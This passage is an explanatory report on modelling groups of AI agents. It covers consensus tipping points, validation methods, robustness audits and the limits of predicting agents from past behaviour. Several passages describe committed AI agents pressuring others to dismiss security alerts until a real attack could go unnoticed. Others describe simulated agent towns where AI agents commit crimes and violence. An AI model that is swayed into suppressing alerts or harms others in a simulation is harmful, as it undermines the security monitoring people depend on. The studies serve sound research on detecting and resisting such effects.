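The fixed points of the group are the solutions of *m* = tanh(β(*m* + *h*)), where the S-shaped curve on the right-hand side crosses the diagonal line. If the agents lean slightly towards A, so that *h* is small and positive, and β is high enough, the curve crosses the diagonal three times, giving a stable state near A, a stable state near B, and an unstable state between them. A group moves to whichever stable state is on its side of the unstable one.

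A stronger leaning shifts the curve, which brings the B state and the unstable point closer together until they merge and vanish. At that moment the curve only touches the diagonal, so its slope there is 1. This is enough to find the boundary:

1. The slope of the curve at a fixed point is β(1 − *m*²).
2. Setting the slope to 1 gives *m* = −√(1 − 1/β), with a minus sign because the group is on the B side. This requires β to be at least 1.
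3. Rearranging the fixed-point equation gives *h* = artanh(*m*)/β − *m*, where artanh is the inverse of tanh.
4. Substituting *m* gives the largest leaning at which the group can still get stuck:

*h*_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β.

A metastable state exists if β is above 1 and the leaning, in either direction, is smaller than *h*_c, which is about 0.14 for β = 1.5 and 0.27 for β = 2. With β = 2 and a leaning towards A just below *h*_c, an agent facing an evenly split group chooses A about 74% of the time, so a group can get stuck on B even when its agents individually have a clear preference for A.

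Near the boundary, measurement errors can change the forecast. With a leaning of 0.13, a group can get stuck if β is 1.6, where *h*_c is 0.17, but not if β is 1.4, where *h*_c is 0.11. Rewording the prompt changed both the leaning and β in the earlier measurements, so it can move a pair of opinions across the boundary.

### How often do the measured agents fall inside it?

More than 60% of the 100 opinion pairs were inside the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers chose the pairs, and most were political, so these shares do not show how often deployed agents face such choices. Larger models tended to have a higher β than smaller models in the same family, which makes metastable states more likely, but the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5. In two of the three families, the larger model also had slightly stronger leanings,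 which make metastable states less likely.

To test the boundary, the researchers picked 20 random pairs for each of the nine models. They ran ten simulations per pair, each starting with 95% of the group on the side that the agents did not favour. Groups inside the boundary tended to stay there, and groups outside it tended to return. This is good evidence that one agent's responses can be used to predict the group's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about deployed agents, because the simulated agents faced the same kind of prompt as in the measurement.

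### When committed agents leave

Committed agents change the balance that the others see. If there are *z* committed agents for every ordinary one, all supporting B, an ordinary agent sees the balance

*m*_seen = (*m* − *z*)/(1 + *z*),

and the fixed-point equation becomes *m* = tanh(β(*m*_seen + *h*)). The *tipping point* is the value of *z* at which the state near A disappears.

Suppose the marketplace's 4,000 agents have β = 1.5 and *h* = 0.1. The tipping point is then about 0.19, so roughly 740 committed agents would move the population from A to B. Because *h* is below 0.14, the population would stay with B after the committed agents left. Moving it back would take only about 100 agents committed to A, since the ordinary agents already lean toward A.

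In an experiment with Gemma, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 committed agents to 50 ordinary ones that had settled on gender self-identification. The group switched and did not switch back when the committed agents left. When the topic was renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 committed agents had only a temporary effect.

The researchers also changed the number of committed agents step by step, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. For the gender pair, groups with the same number of committed agents held opposite opinions depending on the direction of the change, an effect called *hysteresis*. Across models and opinion pairs, the average tipping points were close to the formula's predictions, although individual cases were scattered around them.

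Delay may account for part of the hysteresis. The group had 50 update steps to adjust to each new number of committed agents. If a step is one agent's decision, as in the paper's other simulations, each agent reconsidered only about once before the measurement began.

The formula also assumes that every agent sees every other agent. On a network with a few highly connected hubs, Passaro and colleagues found that the median share of committed agents needed to tip a group was 3% when those agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest contacts.

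### Groups that return

Magistrali and Shani tested recovery with their groups of 12 agents judging a security alert. Six committed agents dismissed the alert for 5 or 30 rounds, then the researchers replaced them with new ordinary agents. The table gives the ordinary agents' average probability of dismissing the late-record alert, over eight runs for each duration.

| | 5 rounds of pressure | 30 rounds of pressure |
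|---|---|---|
| Before the pressure | 0.529 | 0.543 |
| Last three rounds of pressure | 0.696 | 0.658 |
| Last five of 30 recovery rounds | 0.529 | 0.531 |

Both final averages were within the range that the researchers had forecast from undisturbed logs, and six times as much pressure had no lasting effect. Individual groups varied, though, and only five of the eight in each condition ended within 0.05 of their own starting level. For the missing-record alert, the average fell from nearly 0.6 under pressure to about 0.25 after the short attack and 0.23 after the long one, close to the normal level for that alert.

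Replacement makes recovery easier, because half the group starts again with empty memories. In another set of runs, the researchers compared it with two harder cases: turning the committed agents into ordinary ones with memories from the period of pressure, and removing them while leaving the other six agents with their memories. The averages still returned to 0.546 and 0.535, respectively, compared with 0.522 after replacement, though each method had only four runs.

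### The case for a single stable state

The fitted model of these groups explains the return. It uses the function *F*(*m*) described earlier, which converts a group's current average into the average of its next responses. If the slope of *F* is below 1 everywhere, the averages of two groups that start apart move closer together with every step. Two different averages therefore cannot both stay constant, so there is only one stable state.

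The slope of *F* can't exceed five times the largest step in the response function *g*(*d*), because each agent remembers five partners. For the fitted responses, this bound is 0.904. When Magistrali and Shani resampled the undisturbed runs, the 95% interval for the bound was 0.783 to 1.021. Because the interval extends above 1, the data do not quite guarantee a single state. The estimate is weakest for the step from four to five remembered dismissals, because the logs contain few decisions by agents that remembered five.

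A bound above 1 would not prove that a second state exists, because the bound applies the steepest step everywhere, whereas *F* averages over all the steps. Without committed agents, the steepest slope of *F* over the range of averages that the model can sustain was 0.61, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.67. The fitted model therefore almost certainly has one stable state, though real agents may behave differently from the model.

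Logs can also miss a second stable state. The researchers built an artificial population with two stable states and fitted their model to its undisturbed behaviour. When the log included the situations in which the response rose steeply, the model correctly predicted that a shift would persist. When the log lacked those situations, the fitted response was nearly flat and gave no sign of a second state.

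### Why the results differ

Both studies apply the criterion that a second stable state requires a response with a slope above 1. The steepest slope of the curve that De Marzo and colleagues fitted is β. The studies measured different agents and found different slopes.

The choice of language model probably explains part of the difference. All the recovery experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, which had a relatively low β in De Marzo and colleagues' measurements and did not get stuck on the gender pair. In De Nobili's experiments, this model's strong preference for one answer produced gradual rather than abrupt changes. Based on the first study, one would expect such agents to return to their original average.

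The setups differ in other ways too:

| | De Marzo and colleagues | Magistrali and Shani |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent sees | Every other agent's current opinion | Its last five meetings |
| Memory | None | Five meetings |
| Reward for agreement | None | 100 points for matching, minus 50 for differing |
| Temperature | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The reward should make agents more inclined to conform, so it can't easily explain why the second study found no metastable state. The short memory is a better candidate. If agents always joined the majority of their last five partners, the steepest slope of *F* would be 1.875, whereas it would have no such limit if they saw and joined the majority of the whole group. But 1.875 is still above 1, so a five-meeting memory does not rule out a second state.

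Consensus on either word was stable in some of the groups that Flint and colleagues modelled, which had the same memory length and rewards. Ashery and colleagues also found that most groups kept an established name indefinitely unless a committed minority was large enough to overturn it. The share required ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. Groups running Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the weaker of two names even without committed agents. Whether a consensus persists therefore depends on the model and the options it is given, even under nearly identical rules.

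The evidence on temperature is mixed. Magistrali and Shani recalculated their bound for lower temperatures and got 1.03 at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.19 at 0.2, but did not run groups at those settings. Okawa found that debating agents quickly settled on a biased consensus at low temperatures and resisted it better at high ones. De Marzo and colleagues found that temperature hardly affected the response curves they measured.

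Neither study ran the same model on the same question under both setups, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed. A modeller can test for a second state by starting identical groups from opposite majorities and checking whether they end in the same place. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) varied the starting average in groups asked what percentage of the Earth's surface is water. Groups of Qwen agents moved to about 71% from starting averages of both 15% and 90%, while groups of DeepSeek agents stayed near their starting average. The marketplace operator could run one small trial group that starts with contract A and another that starts with B.

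### Why the average does not predict a crossing

An operator may care less about the average than about a threshold, such as the point at which agents dismiss so many alerts that a real attack would go unnoticed. Magistrali and Shani count a group as past the threshold when, for three rounds in a row, at least 75% of its ordinary agents have dismissed the alert in their latest decision.

Two groups with the same average can cross such a threshold at very different rates. Suppose six agents each dismiss an alert with probability 0.54, independently in every round. At least five of them dismiss it in 15% of rounds, and the chance of this happening in three given rounds in a row is 0.35%. If the probability is instead 0.74 for a long stretch and then 0.34 for an equally long one, the average is still 0.54, but the chance of three such rounds in a row rises to about 6.6%, nearly twenty times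 as high. How often a group crosses the threshold depends on how widely it fluctuates and how long each fluctuation lasts, which can't be worked out from the average.

Some groups also crossed the threshold with no committed agents present. After the researchers removed the committed agents from four groups, the remaining agents in all four fell below the threshold within nine rounds. All four groups crossed it again between rounds 48 and 56, although their average at the end of the run was close to its original level. Groups with replaced or converted agents did not cross again, but the researchers followed them for only 55 and 60 rounds, compared with 90 for the groups whose committed agents were removed. One of eight groups in the main experiment and three of eight in a repeat crossed without ever meeting a committed agent.

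Crossings also did not follow the average when committed agents were present. As the number of committed agents rose from one to six, the number of groups that crossed within 20 rounds was 0, 0, 2, 4, 2 and 4 out of four. The samples are small, and the share of ordinary agents needed to cross varies because the threshold has to be a whole number of agents. It was eight of ten in one case and five of six in another.

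In groups of 48 with 16 committed agents, the average was lower than forecast, which should have delayed any crossing. But the estimated median crossing came at round 6, earlier than the predicted median of between rounds 11 and 58. Only four groups took part, and two never crossed. In another experiment, letting agents read one another's reasons lowered the average under attack from 69.9% to 64.8%, but the groups crossed slightly sooner, after an average of 16.5 rounds instead of 19.7.

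A modeller might look for signs that a tipping point is near instead of trying to predict its exact date. Near a true tipping point, a population recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow larger and last longer. Magistrali and Shani looked for these signs in 84 runs, 18 of which crossed the threshold. They set an alarm based on the size of the fluctuations to go off in at most 10% of the periods with no crossing ahead. It gave advance warning of only one of the 18 crossings. If the crossings were chance fluctuations around a single stable state, the alarm had no loss of stability to detect.

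## How can a model be validated without a theory of how the agents decide?

Without an accepted theory of how AI agents decide, the evidence for a model has to come from its predictions. Researchers who use language models to simulate human societies have a similar problem because they can't inspect how their simulated people decide. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed these simulations and found that many of the validation tests were weak.

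The review drew on a March 2025 search of the Scopus database, which returned 209 papers, and on the reference lists of the relevant ones. It included 35 studies in which several language-model agents interacted and the aim was to reproduce human social behaviour. One person classified all the studies, so there was no independent check on the classification.

As a main test, 14 studies checked whether their results resembled a well-known social pattern, 12 used the judgement of people or language models, and 12 compared their results with human data. Some studies used more than one of these tests. Fifteen studies relied only on subjective assessments, such as whether the behaviour looked believable. Most studies ran their simulation only once.

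A believable simulation can still be wrong about what it is meant to explain. Suppose researchers simulate a social network to find out how a feed algorithm affects the spread of news. Even if raters can't tell the simulated posts from human ones, the simulated users may share news far more than real users do. Larooij and Törnberg argue that validation should test the behaviour that matters for the simulation's purpose, which here is sharing. Raters are also unreliable, because people struggle to recognise machine-written text even when statistical comparisons find clear differences, and language models acting as judges tend to favour their own output.

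The review's minimum standard is that a test should match the model's purpose, use evidence from outside the model, and give similar results over repeated runs. Cost is one obstacle to repetition. In the review's example, a run has 100 agents that each interact ten times per step for 100 steps. The 100,000 model calls this requires cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025. Trying ten values for each of two parameters, with ten runs per combination, would cost $5,000. With the larger GPT-4.1, it would cost $100,000 at the prices given in the review, although the review puts the figure at $500,000.

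### Which objections apply to AI agents?

Differences between language models and people, such as stereotyped portrayals of social groups, no longer matter when the population being modelled consists of AI agents. Whether agents merely repeat published findings also matters much less. However, an agent may still recognise a famous experiment and answer as the literature describes, then act differently in an ordinary trade with the same payoffs.

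The objections about opacity, random variation and rival rules that produce the same pattern still apply. Believability is even weaker evidence for AI agents than for simulated people, because raters know how people behave, but few have seen how thousands of trading agents behave together.

An operator can often restart a group of AI agents from the same position and see how much the outcome varies, which nobody can do with a human society.

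### Four tests of increasing strength

A small error may only mean that the outcome was easy to predict, so every test needs a simple baseline for comparison. One common measure is

skill = 1 − (model's error ÷ baseline's error).

If the marketplace model misses the average price by $1.80 and the baseline misses it by $2, the skill is 0.1, which means the model's error is only 10% smaller than the baseline's.

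The weakest test is whether the model reproduces a pattern that wasn't used to fit it. For example, a model fitted to average prices might also reproduce how much prices vary from day to day. This test can reject a decision rule that can't produce the pattern, such as one in which agents decide independently and the totals vary too little, but it can't show that a rule is correct. The baseline is a population of agents that choose at random under the same market rules.

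A stronger test is to predict how the population behaves under conditions left out of the fitting, such as new products or larger groups. This can catch overfitting, where a model fits accidental features of its data. It can also reveal a missing variable, if that variable differs in the new conditions. The model should predict more accurately than two baselines, one that assumes nothing changes and one that interpolates between known conditions.

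In a test of this kind, Yang used the earlier measurements of how strongly a group's written opinions influence a single agent to predict which of five language models would produce groups that converge. The predictions were right for all five models, but someone who knew only that two of them would converge would have had a one in ten chance of guessing the right pair.

Predicting the effect of an intervention is harder, because the model has to get causes right. Suppose one model assumes that agents buy because prices are low, and another assumes that they copy each other. Both may predict ordinary days well, but their predictions will differ if the operator hides other agents' purchases. The first baseline for comparison is a prediction that the intervention has no effect, and the second is a constant guess, which would have passed Magistrali and Shani's first test. Unplanned events such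 as the Moltbook shutdown are less useful as tests, because several things change at once and people usually explain the effects only afterwards.

The strongest test is a sealed forecast of later data, especially one that covers an intervention. Fixing the prediction and scoring rule in advance prevents the modeller from picking the measure or settings that make the model look best. Later data can also expose changes in the population since the model was fitted, such as new agents or updated language models. The baseline for comparison is persistence, which assumes that next week will resemble last week, adjusted for any regular weekly pattern.

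Simulation-based calibration only checks the fitting procedure on records that the model itself generated, so it cannot replace any of these tests.

### Patterns that appear without any behaviour

Before using a pattern as a test, Itkin checks whether agents that decide at random also produce it. If they do, the pattern comes from the rules of the simulation and is no evidence about how the agents decide.

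Itkin applied this screen to EconAgent, the simulated economy of working and spending households described earlier. Its creators reported that it reproduced two regularities of real economies: Okun's law, by which output falls as unemployment rises (correlation −0.918), and the Phillips curve, by which inflation tends to be lower when unemployment is higher (correlation −0.619).

Output in EconAgent depends almost entirely on the number of households that work. Suppose each of 100 households produces one unit when it works. If 90 work, output is 90 and unemployment is 10%, and if 80 work, output is 80 and unemployment is 20%. The correlation between output and unemployment is −1 no matter how the households decide. When Itkin replaced the work decision with a coin toss, the correlation was −0.998, stronger than with language models. Okun's law in EconAgent is therefore an accounting identity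 that follows from how output and unemployment are defined.

The Phillips curve passes the screen. Wages in EconAgent respond to the balance of supply and demand for goods, with no direct link from employment to wages, so the curve depends on what households decide. Itkin wrote a rule that makes households more likely to work when prices are rising, then fitted a twelve-parameter surrogate to the decisions it produced. The surrogate economy had a Phillips-curve correlation of −0.569, close to the published value, which was not used in the fitting. A rule without this tendency produced almost no correlation.

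Itkin also tested rival mechanisms. Work decisions that respond to prices could produce correlations as strong as −0.80. A mechanism based on spending reached only about −0.43, and one in which employment affects later work decisions gave a positive correlation. The published value favours the first mechanism over the other two, but spending could also have explained a weaker correlation. The match also depends on the economy's size, since the correlation strengthened from −0.29 with 20 households to −0.86 with 500.

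A marketplace has accounting identities too. If the operator charges a fixed fee per deal, total fees rise with the number of deals even when every simulated agent decides at random.

Replacing language models with simple rules is a less drastic comparison. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of AI developers, benchmark makers, customers, funders and regulators, in which either language models or fixed rules can make the strategic decisions. A result that appears in both versions probably comes from the structure of the simulated market, such as benchmarks that reward abilities other than the ones customers need. The researchers use the fixed-rule version for statistics and the language-model version mainly to examine the reasons agents give. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions.

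### Did the agents influence one another?

When a group ends in agreement, its members may have averaged their opinions, or they may all have moved to an answer that the language model was already biased towards. To tell which happened, Yang starts groups from different average opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 and fits a line to the final average as a function of the initial one. The slope is 1 if the agents average their opinions, because the final average then equals the initial one, and 0 if they move to the answer the model was biased towards, because every group then ends in the same place.

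Intermediate cases follow from a simple model. In each round, an agent's new opinion is a weighted average of three things: its neighbours' opinions with weight γ, the prior belief *p* with weight η, and the agent's own initial opinion with the remaining weight. Let *m*₀ be the group's initial average. If all agents have equal influence, the final average *m* satisfies

*m* = γ*m* + (1 − γ − η)*m*₀ + η*p*,

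which gives

*m* = (1 − κ)*m*₀ + κ*p*, with κ = η/(1 − γ).

The slope is 1 − κ, and the group's average shifts by κ(*p* − *m*₀). With γ = 0.4 and η = 0.3, κ is 0.5, so a group with a starting average of 80 and a prior belief of 20 ends at an average of 50.

Yang tested six claims with four language models. On four of the claims, including ones about remote work and nuclear power, no model's groups shifted by more than 1.5 points on average. On the claim that the Earth is flat, agreement fell by 46 points for Claude and GPT-5.5 and by 18 for DeepSeek, but by less than 1 for Gemini. A Claude agent questioned alone rated this claim at about 2, and the Claude groups started at 48 on average, so the formula predicts a shift of −46 if the prior belief fully determines the outcome. The measured shift was −46.2.

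The flat-Earth result might also have arisen because the prior belief lies at the end of the scale, where any error could only go one way. Yang therefore added factual questions with answers nearer the middle, including the one about the Earth's surface described earlier. Qwen had a slope of about zero on all three questions. Claude and GPT-5.5 had slopes near zero on two, but 0.72 on the share of water in the human body. Gemini's slopes were all 0.89 or higher.

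In 2023, Chuang and colleagues attributed agreement among language-model agents to a built-in bias towards accurate answers. Yang's results suggest that this explanation applies only to settled facts, and only for some models. However, Yang used newer models, so the results can't show what happened in the original groups.

The slope alone can mislead. Agents that never change their opinions also give a slope of 1, so the modeller has to check that opinions moved closer together. Groups that follow a majority can give a slope above 1. With the earlier values of β = 1.5 and no leaning, groups that start with a balance of opinion of −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 end at −0.86, −0.86, 0.86 and 0.86. A straight line through these points has a slope of about 1.7. Plotting the individual groups would show the jump between two stable states, which the slope does not show.

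Yang calls agreement that comes from a prior belief an artefact. That is fair if the simulation is meant to show how people reach agreement, but in a population of AI agents the prior belief is part of the behaviour to be modelled. For forecasting, it still matters whether agents agree because of a prior belief or because they influence each other. If marketplace agents use contract A because others do, a fleet of agents that always uses contract B might lead them to switch. The fleet would have much less effect if they use A because their language model is biased towards it.

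### Changing the prompt, the model and the random seed

A robustness audit repeats a simulation with reasonable changes to its design and checks whether the conclusion still holds. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

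Pairs of agents played ten rounds of a game. Their instructions, to be strategic and maximise their own payoff, were written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. With 30 runs per format, GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted list than with the paragraph. Formatting changed cooperation by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. An audit that used only DeepSeek would have missed the other models' sensitivity to formatting.

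Other changes mattered less. Changing how the prompt presented the game's history usually shifted cooperation by less than 10 points. In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation posted on a network. Linking slightly more agents to others with similar views raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 46% to 54%. Changing how much agents remembered had no significant effect.

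Ye and colleagues argue that a result that changes with the network may still hold for certain networks, because a different network is a different social situation, whereas one that changes with the format of the same instructions depends on a detail of the implementation. They recommend that researchers decide in advance which changes to test and how to judge whether the conclusion still holds. A simulation used to suggest a hypothesis needs only a modest audit, one used to explain a cause needs more, and one used to guide policy needs the most.

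Thousands of owners format the instructions for their deployed agents in different ways, and the marketplace model has to reflect that mix. A modeller should therefore take test prompts from actual instructions where possible, and should not average out the effect of formatting as if it were noise.

### Are the parameters wrong, or the structure?

A model may fit badly because its parameter values are poor, or because it lacks something that no parameter values can supply. Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, propose a way to tell the difference. The modeller runs the model with many plausible settings, measures several kinds of error for each, and discards every setting that another one beats on all of them. For example, a setting that misses the price by $3 and the number of deals by 50 is discarded if another misses the price by $2 and the number of deals by 40. The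 remaining settings form the *model capacity frontier*, the best combinations of errors that the model can achieve. If the whole frontier is too far from the data, the model's structure probably needs to change.

One study simulated a crowd of about 12,000 people leaving a university ceremony and compared the results with video from 2025 and 2026. In the first model, everyone waited for a random time and then walked to the nearest exit. None of 512 settings reproduced the main direction of movement. The error ranged only from 1.15 to 1.47, on a scale where 0 is the correct direction, 1 is a right angle to it and 2 is the opposite direction. The simulated area also emptied too quickly, even when people stayed in their seats for as long as was consistent with the video.

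In these results, the error hardly changes with the parameters, and the best fit needs a parameter at the edge of its plausible range. Both are signs of a structural fault. A third sign is that the agents cannot do something people do in the data. People in the video gathered with their families before leaving, which the simulated people could not do.

Zhao and colleagues next let a language model choose where people went. The direction error fell in 15 of 16 settings, but the number of people in the area became less accurate in 15 of 16. The first model had left out gatherings, but crowding at the nearest exits slowed departures and partly made up for the omission. Correcting the destinations removed the crowding, so it no longer offset the missing gatherings. When the researchers let families gather at particular places, the number of people became more accurate in all 16 settings.

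The researchers ran the two versions with language models only once per setting, and used the same two ceremonies to redesign the model and to score it. They plan to test the final version on the 2027 ceremony. The method should also work for AI agents. Suppose a marketplace model predicts too many failed deals at every setting that matches prices, or its best fit needs simulated agents to react to prices far more strongly than the real agents do in test queries. The modeller should then look for a missing input, such as the order in which agents see offers, before trying more parameter values.

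### What can a few runs show?

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents could talk, trade, vote on laws and commit crimes, and they died if they ran out of energy. Four towns each used a different language model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four.

| Town | Survivors | Violence | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
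| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | Strong |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | Extreme | Low |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Extreme | Moderate |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Low | None |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | Medium | Fragile |

Akkil and colleagues write that they did not design the study to rank models, though press coverage such as *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) presented the results as a ranking. Even the Claude town does well on some measures and less well on others. Its agents cast 332 votes, 98% of them in favour, and the researchers regard anything above 85% as a sign of little real debate.

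The researchers ran each setup several times and found the general pattern consistent, but they present results from one representative run per town. One run can show that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. The ten agents in a town don't count as ten independent observations, because a single event can affect them all. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the Grok town with a later Grok model. Across three runs under identical rules, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33 and the number of survivors from 2 to 7.

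A few runs may be enough to establish a large difference between models. If two models didn't differ, all four towns running one of them would have more survivors than all four running the other in only 2 of 70 cases, or about 3%. Ruling out a rare disaster takes far more runs. After five runs without a collapse, the probability of collapse could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. After 30 such runs, the upper limit is about 10%.

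Explaining an outcome requires a different comparison. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the makers attribute the agents' crimes to having ample time to develop distinct traits. But the Claude agents committed no crimes in the same 15 days, and the Grok agents were all dead within four days, after a rapid series of violent acts. Long exposure was therefore neither sufficient nor, for Grok, necessary for crime. Researchers could measure the effect of time by comparing ordinary towns with towns where they regularly erase the agents' memories.

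Akkil and colleagues also suggest that early records could predict a town's outcome, because the towns differed clearly within the first week. They noticed this after the runs had finished, and the Grok town had already reached its outcome by the end of that week. A proper test would record forecasts after a day or two of new runs and compare them with a baseline that predicts the usual outcome for each language model.

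### Testing a model on later data from deployed agents

None of the studies described so far calibrated a model on records of deployed agents and then tested its forecasts on later records from the same population. Magistrali and Shani made sealed forecasts, but for small laboratory groups. The simulation of copying on the German wikis used records of agents acting outside a laboratory, but the researchers compared it with the edits they had already studied. Zhao and colleagues plan a test for 2027, but it concerns people rather than AI agents.

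A marketplace operator could run such a test as follows:

1. Fit the model to the older records and use more recent ones to choose between versions.
2. Write down the final model, the baselines, the outcomes to predict and the scoring rule, and give a dated copy to someone outside the team.
3. Forecast a range for each outcome, such as one that should contain the daily price 90% of the time.
4. During the test, log every change to the site's ranking, the agents' instructions and the language models.
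5. Score all the forecasts, including those for days on which something unexpected happened.

Step 3 matters because a model can predict the average well and still be overconfident. If the 90% ranges contain the price on only 60% of days, the operator will underestimate the chance of an extreme price. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether most agents will switch contracts, the forecast should be a probability. A standard score is the squared difference between this probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the switch happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Only the average score over many forecasts is informative.

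The test also has to last long enough. Suppose the model's daily error is on average half a percentage point smaller than the baseline's, and the daily advantage has a standard deviation of two points. After *n* independent days, the average advantage has a standard error of 2/√*n* points. It takes 64 days for half a point to equal two standard errors, and longer if consecutive days resemble each other. A language model can easily change in that time. DeepSeek's ten releases under one name came about two months apart on average. If a change occurs during the test, the operator should score the days before and after it separately, even though each period may then be too short to show whether the model beats the baseline.

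## What can past behaviour not reveal about new conditions?

Passing a sealed test on later records shows that a model works under the conditions of that period. But operators often want to know what agents will do under conditions that have rarely or never occurred, such as a new fee or a ban on one type of contract. Even unlimited records of past behaviour would leave some uncertainty about how agents would respond to such changes.

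### Two internal models behind the same behaviour

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an agent that uses an internal model of how its world works to choose its actions. An observer sees the actions and their results but not the model.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and tries to make as many patients recover as possible. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which the treatments do not affect. The AI has learned the effects of both treatments exactly, and the observer has recorded them:

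| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Recover with treatment 0 | Recover with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Not controlled | 60% | 33% | 33% |

Overall, 40% of patients recover with treatment 0 and 60% with treatment 1, so the AI prefers treatment 1. Suppose it must now treat patients who also take a second drug, which keeps everyone's blood pressure under control. The records don't show whether treatment 1 is still the better choice. It worked for every patient with controlled blood pressure, but the other patients may differ in ways nobody recorded, such as fitness, so they may respond differently once their blood pressure is controlled.

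Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both reproduce the table exactly. In one, 80% of patients who take the second drug recover with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0, so the AI chooses treatment 1. In the other, 40% recover with treatment 1 and 80% with treatment 0, so the AI chooses treatment 0.

The records do limit how strongly the AI could prefer either treatment. The second drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already controlled. These patients add 0.4 to the overall recovery rate with treatment 1 and 0.2 with treatment 0, an advantage of 0.2 for treatment 1. The remaining 60% might all recover with one treatment and none with the other, so they can change this advantage by up to 0.6 in either direction. In the AI's internal model, the advantage of treatment 1 is therefore between 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

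The observer could rule out one treatment only if the lower bound on the other's advantage were above zero. Both lower bounds, −0.4 and −0.8, are negative, so the AI could choose either treatment. Recording more patients under the old conditions would not help, because the calculation already treats the recorded frequencies as exact.

### When can an observer rule out a choice?

An observer can rule out a choice when its best possible result under the new condition is worse than the worst possible result of an alternative. Let *q* be the share of past cases in which the new condition already held, and let *r*₁ and *r*₀ be the success rates of choices 1 and 0 in those cases. If the agent knows nothing else about the case and its choice does not affect *q*, the observer can rule out choice 0 when

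*q* *r*₁ > *q* *r*₀ + (1 − *q*).

The left side is calculated as if choice 1 fails in all the remaining cases, and the right side as if choice 0 succeeds in all of them. If 80% of the patients had controlled blood pressure, the recovery rates in the table would make the left side 0.8 and the right side 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. But the inequality can never hold if *q* is one half or less, and *q* is zero for a fee that the marketplace has never charged.

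Bellot and colleagues prove that this limit is exact. Whenever the condition fails, some pair of internal models fits all the observed behaviour and implies opposite preferences. The proof assumes that:

- the agent behaves as if it follows a causal model of its world, whatever its software looks like inside;
- its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the training environment;
- it chooses the action with the highest expected payoff according to its internal model;
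- it knows what the intervention changes;
- the observer can measure the payoff the agent pursues, and the records include every action in every kind of situation.

Deployed agents won't meet these assumptions exactly, and relaxing them usually makes prediction harder. If the AI's beliefs can differ slightly from the true frequencies (by a total variation distance of up to 0.1), the bounds in the medical example widen from −0.4 to −0.55 and from −0.8 to −0.88. If the AI instead pursues its own idea of health, and the observer knows only that at least 90% of recovered patients meet it, the bounds widen to −0.64 and −0.82. Knowing more about the causes of recovery can narrow them.

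The bounds allow for every internal model that fits the records, including contrived ones. Training may favour simpler internal models, which would make real agents more predictable than the bounds suggest. Evidence for this would have to come from outside the old conditions, for example from how agents built on the same language model reacted to earlier rule changes.

Experiments in the deployment can also narrow the bounds, even if they test only part of the planned change. Suppose the marketplace plans a new fee and a new ranking of offers, a combination that occurred in 20% of past cases. If it imposes the fee alone and the new ranking then occurs in 60% of cases, *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The observer can then rule out any choice whose success rate is more than 67 percentage points below an alternative's. The marketplace could also impose both changes on a few agents and measure their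 response directly, but the modeller would still have to simulate what happens when all the agents respond and affect one another.

Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent knows that some part of its surroundings will work differently, but not how, its past behaviour does not rule out any action it might take under the new conditions.

### From one agent to a population

Bellot and colleagues consider a single agent, so applying their result to a population is an inference. Suppose the records leave two internal models equally plausible, one in which an agent accepts the marketplace's new fee and one in which it leaves. If each of the 4,000 agents were independently equally likely to have either model, about half would accept, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

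If all the agents run on the same language model, they may share the same internal model. In that case, either everyone accepts or everyone leaves, and a forecast of 50% is wrong by 50 points either way. As with the shared signals discussed earlier, adding agents does not reduce this error. With five equally common language models that react independently, the typical error would still be 22 points. Real populations should be less extreme, since instructions differ and choices involve chance, but models from different providers may react alike because they learned from similar data.

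Shared signals show up in the records as swings in the daily totals, but uncertainty about a shared internal model may not show up at all, because both candidate models predict the same behaviour until conditions change. The operator should plan for both outcomes instead of relying on their average.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas described a related problem, now called the Lucas critique. He argued that people choose their decision rules to suit their circumstances, so "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models" (quoted in *Spatial-SIR with Network Structure and Behavior*, 2021). The 2021 paper applies this argument to epidemics and warns that policymakers who ignore people's reactions may choose very costly lockdown rules.

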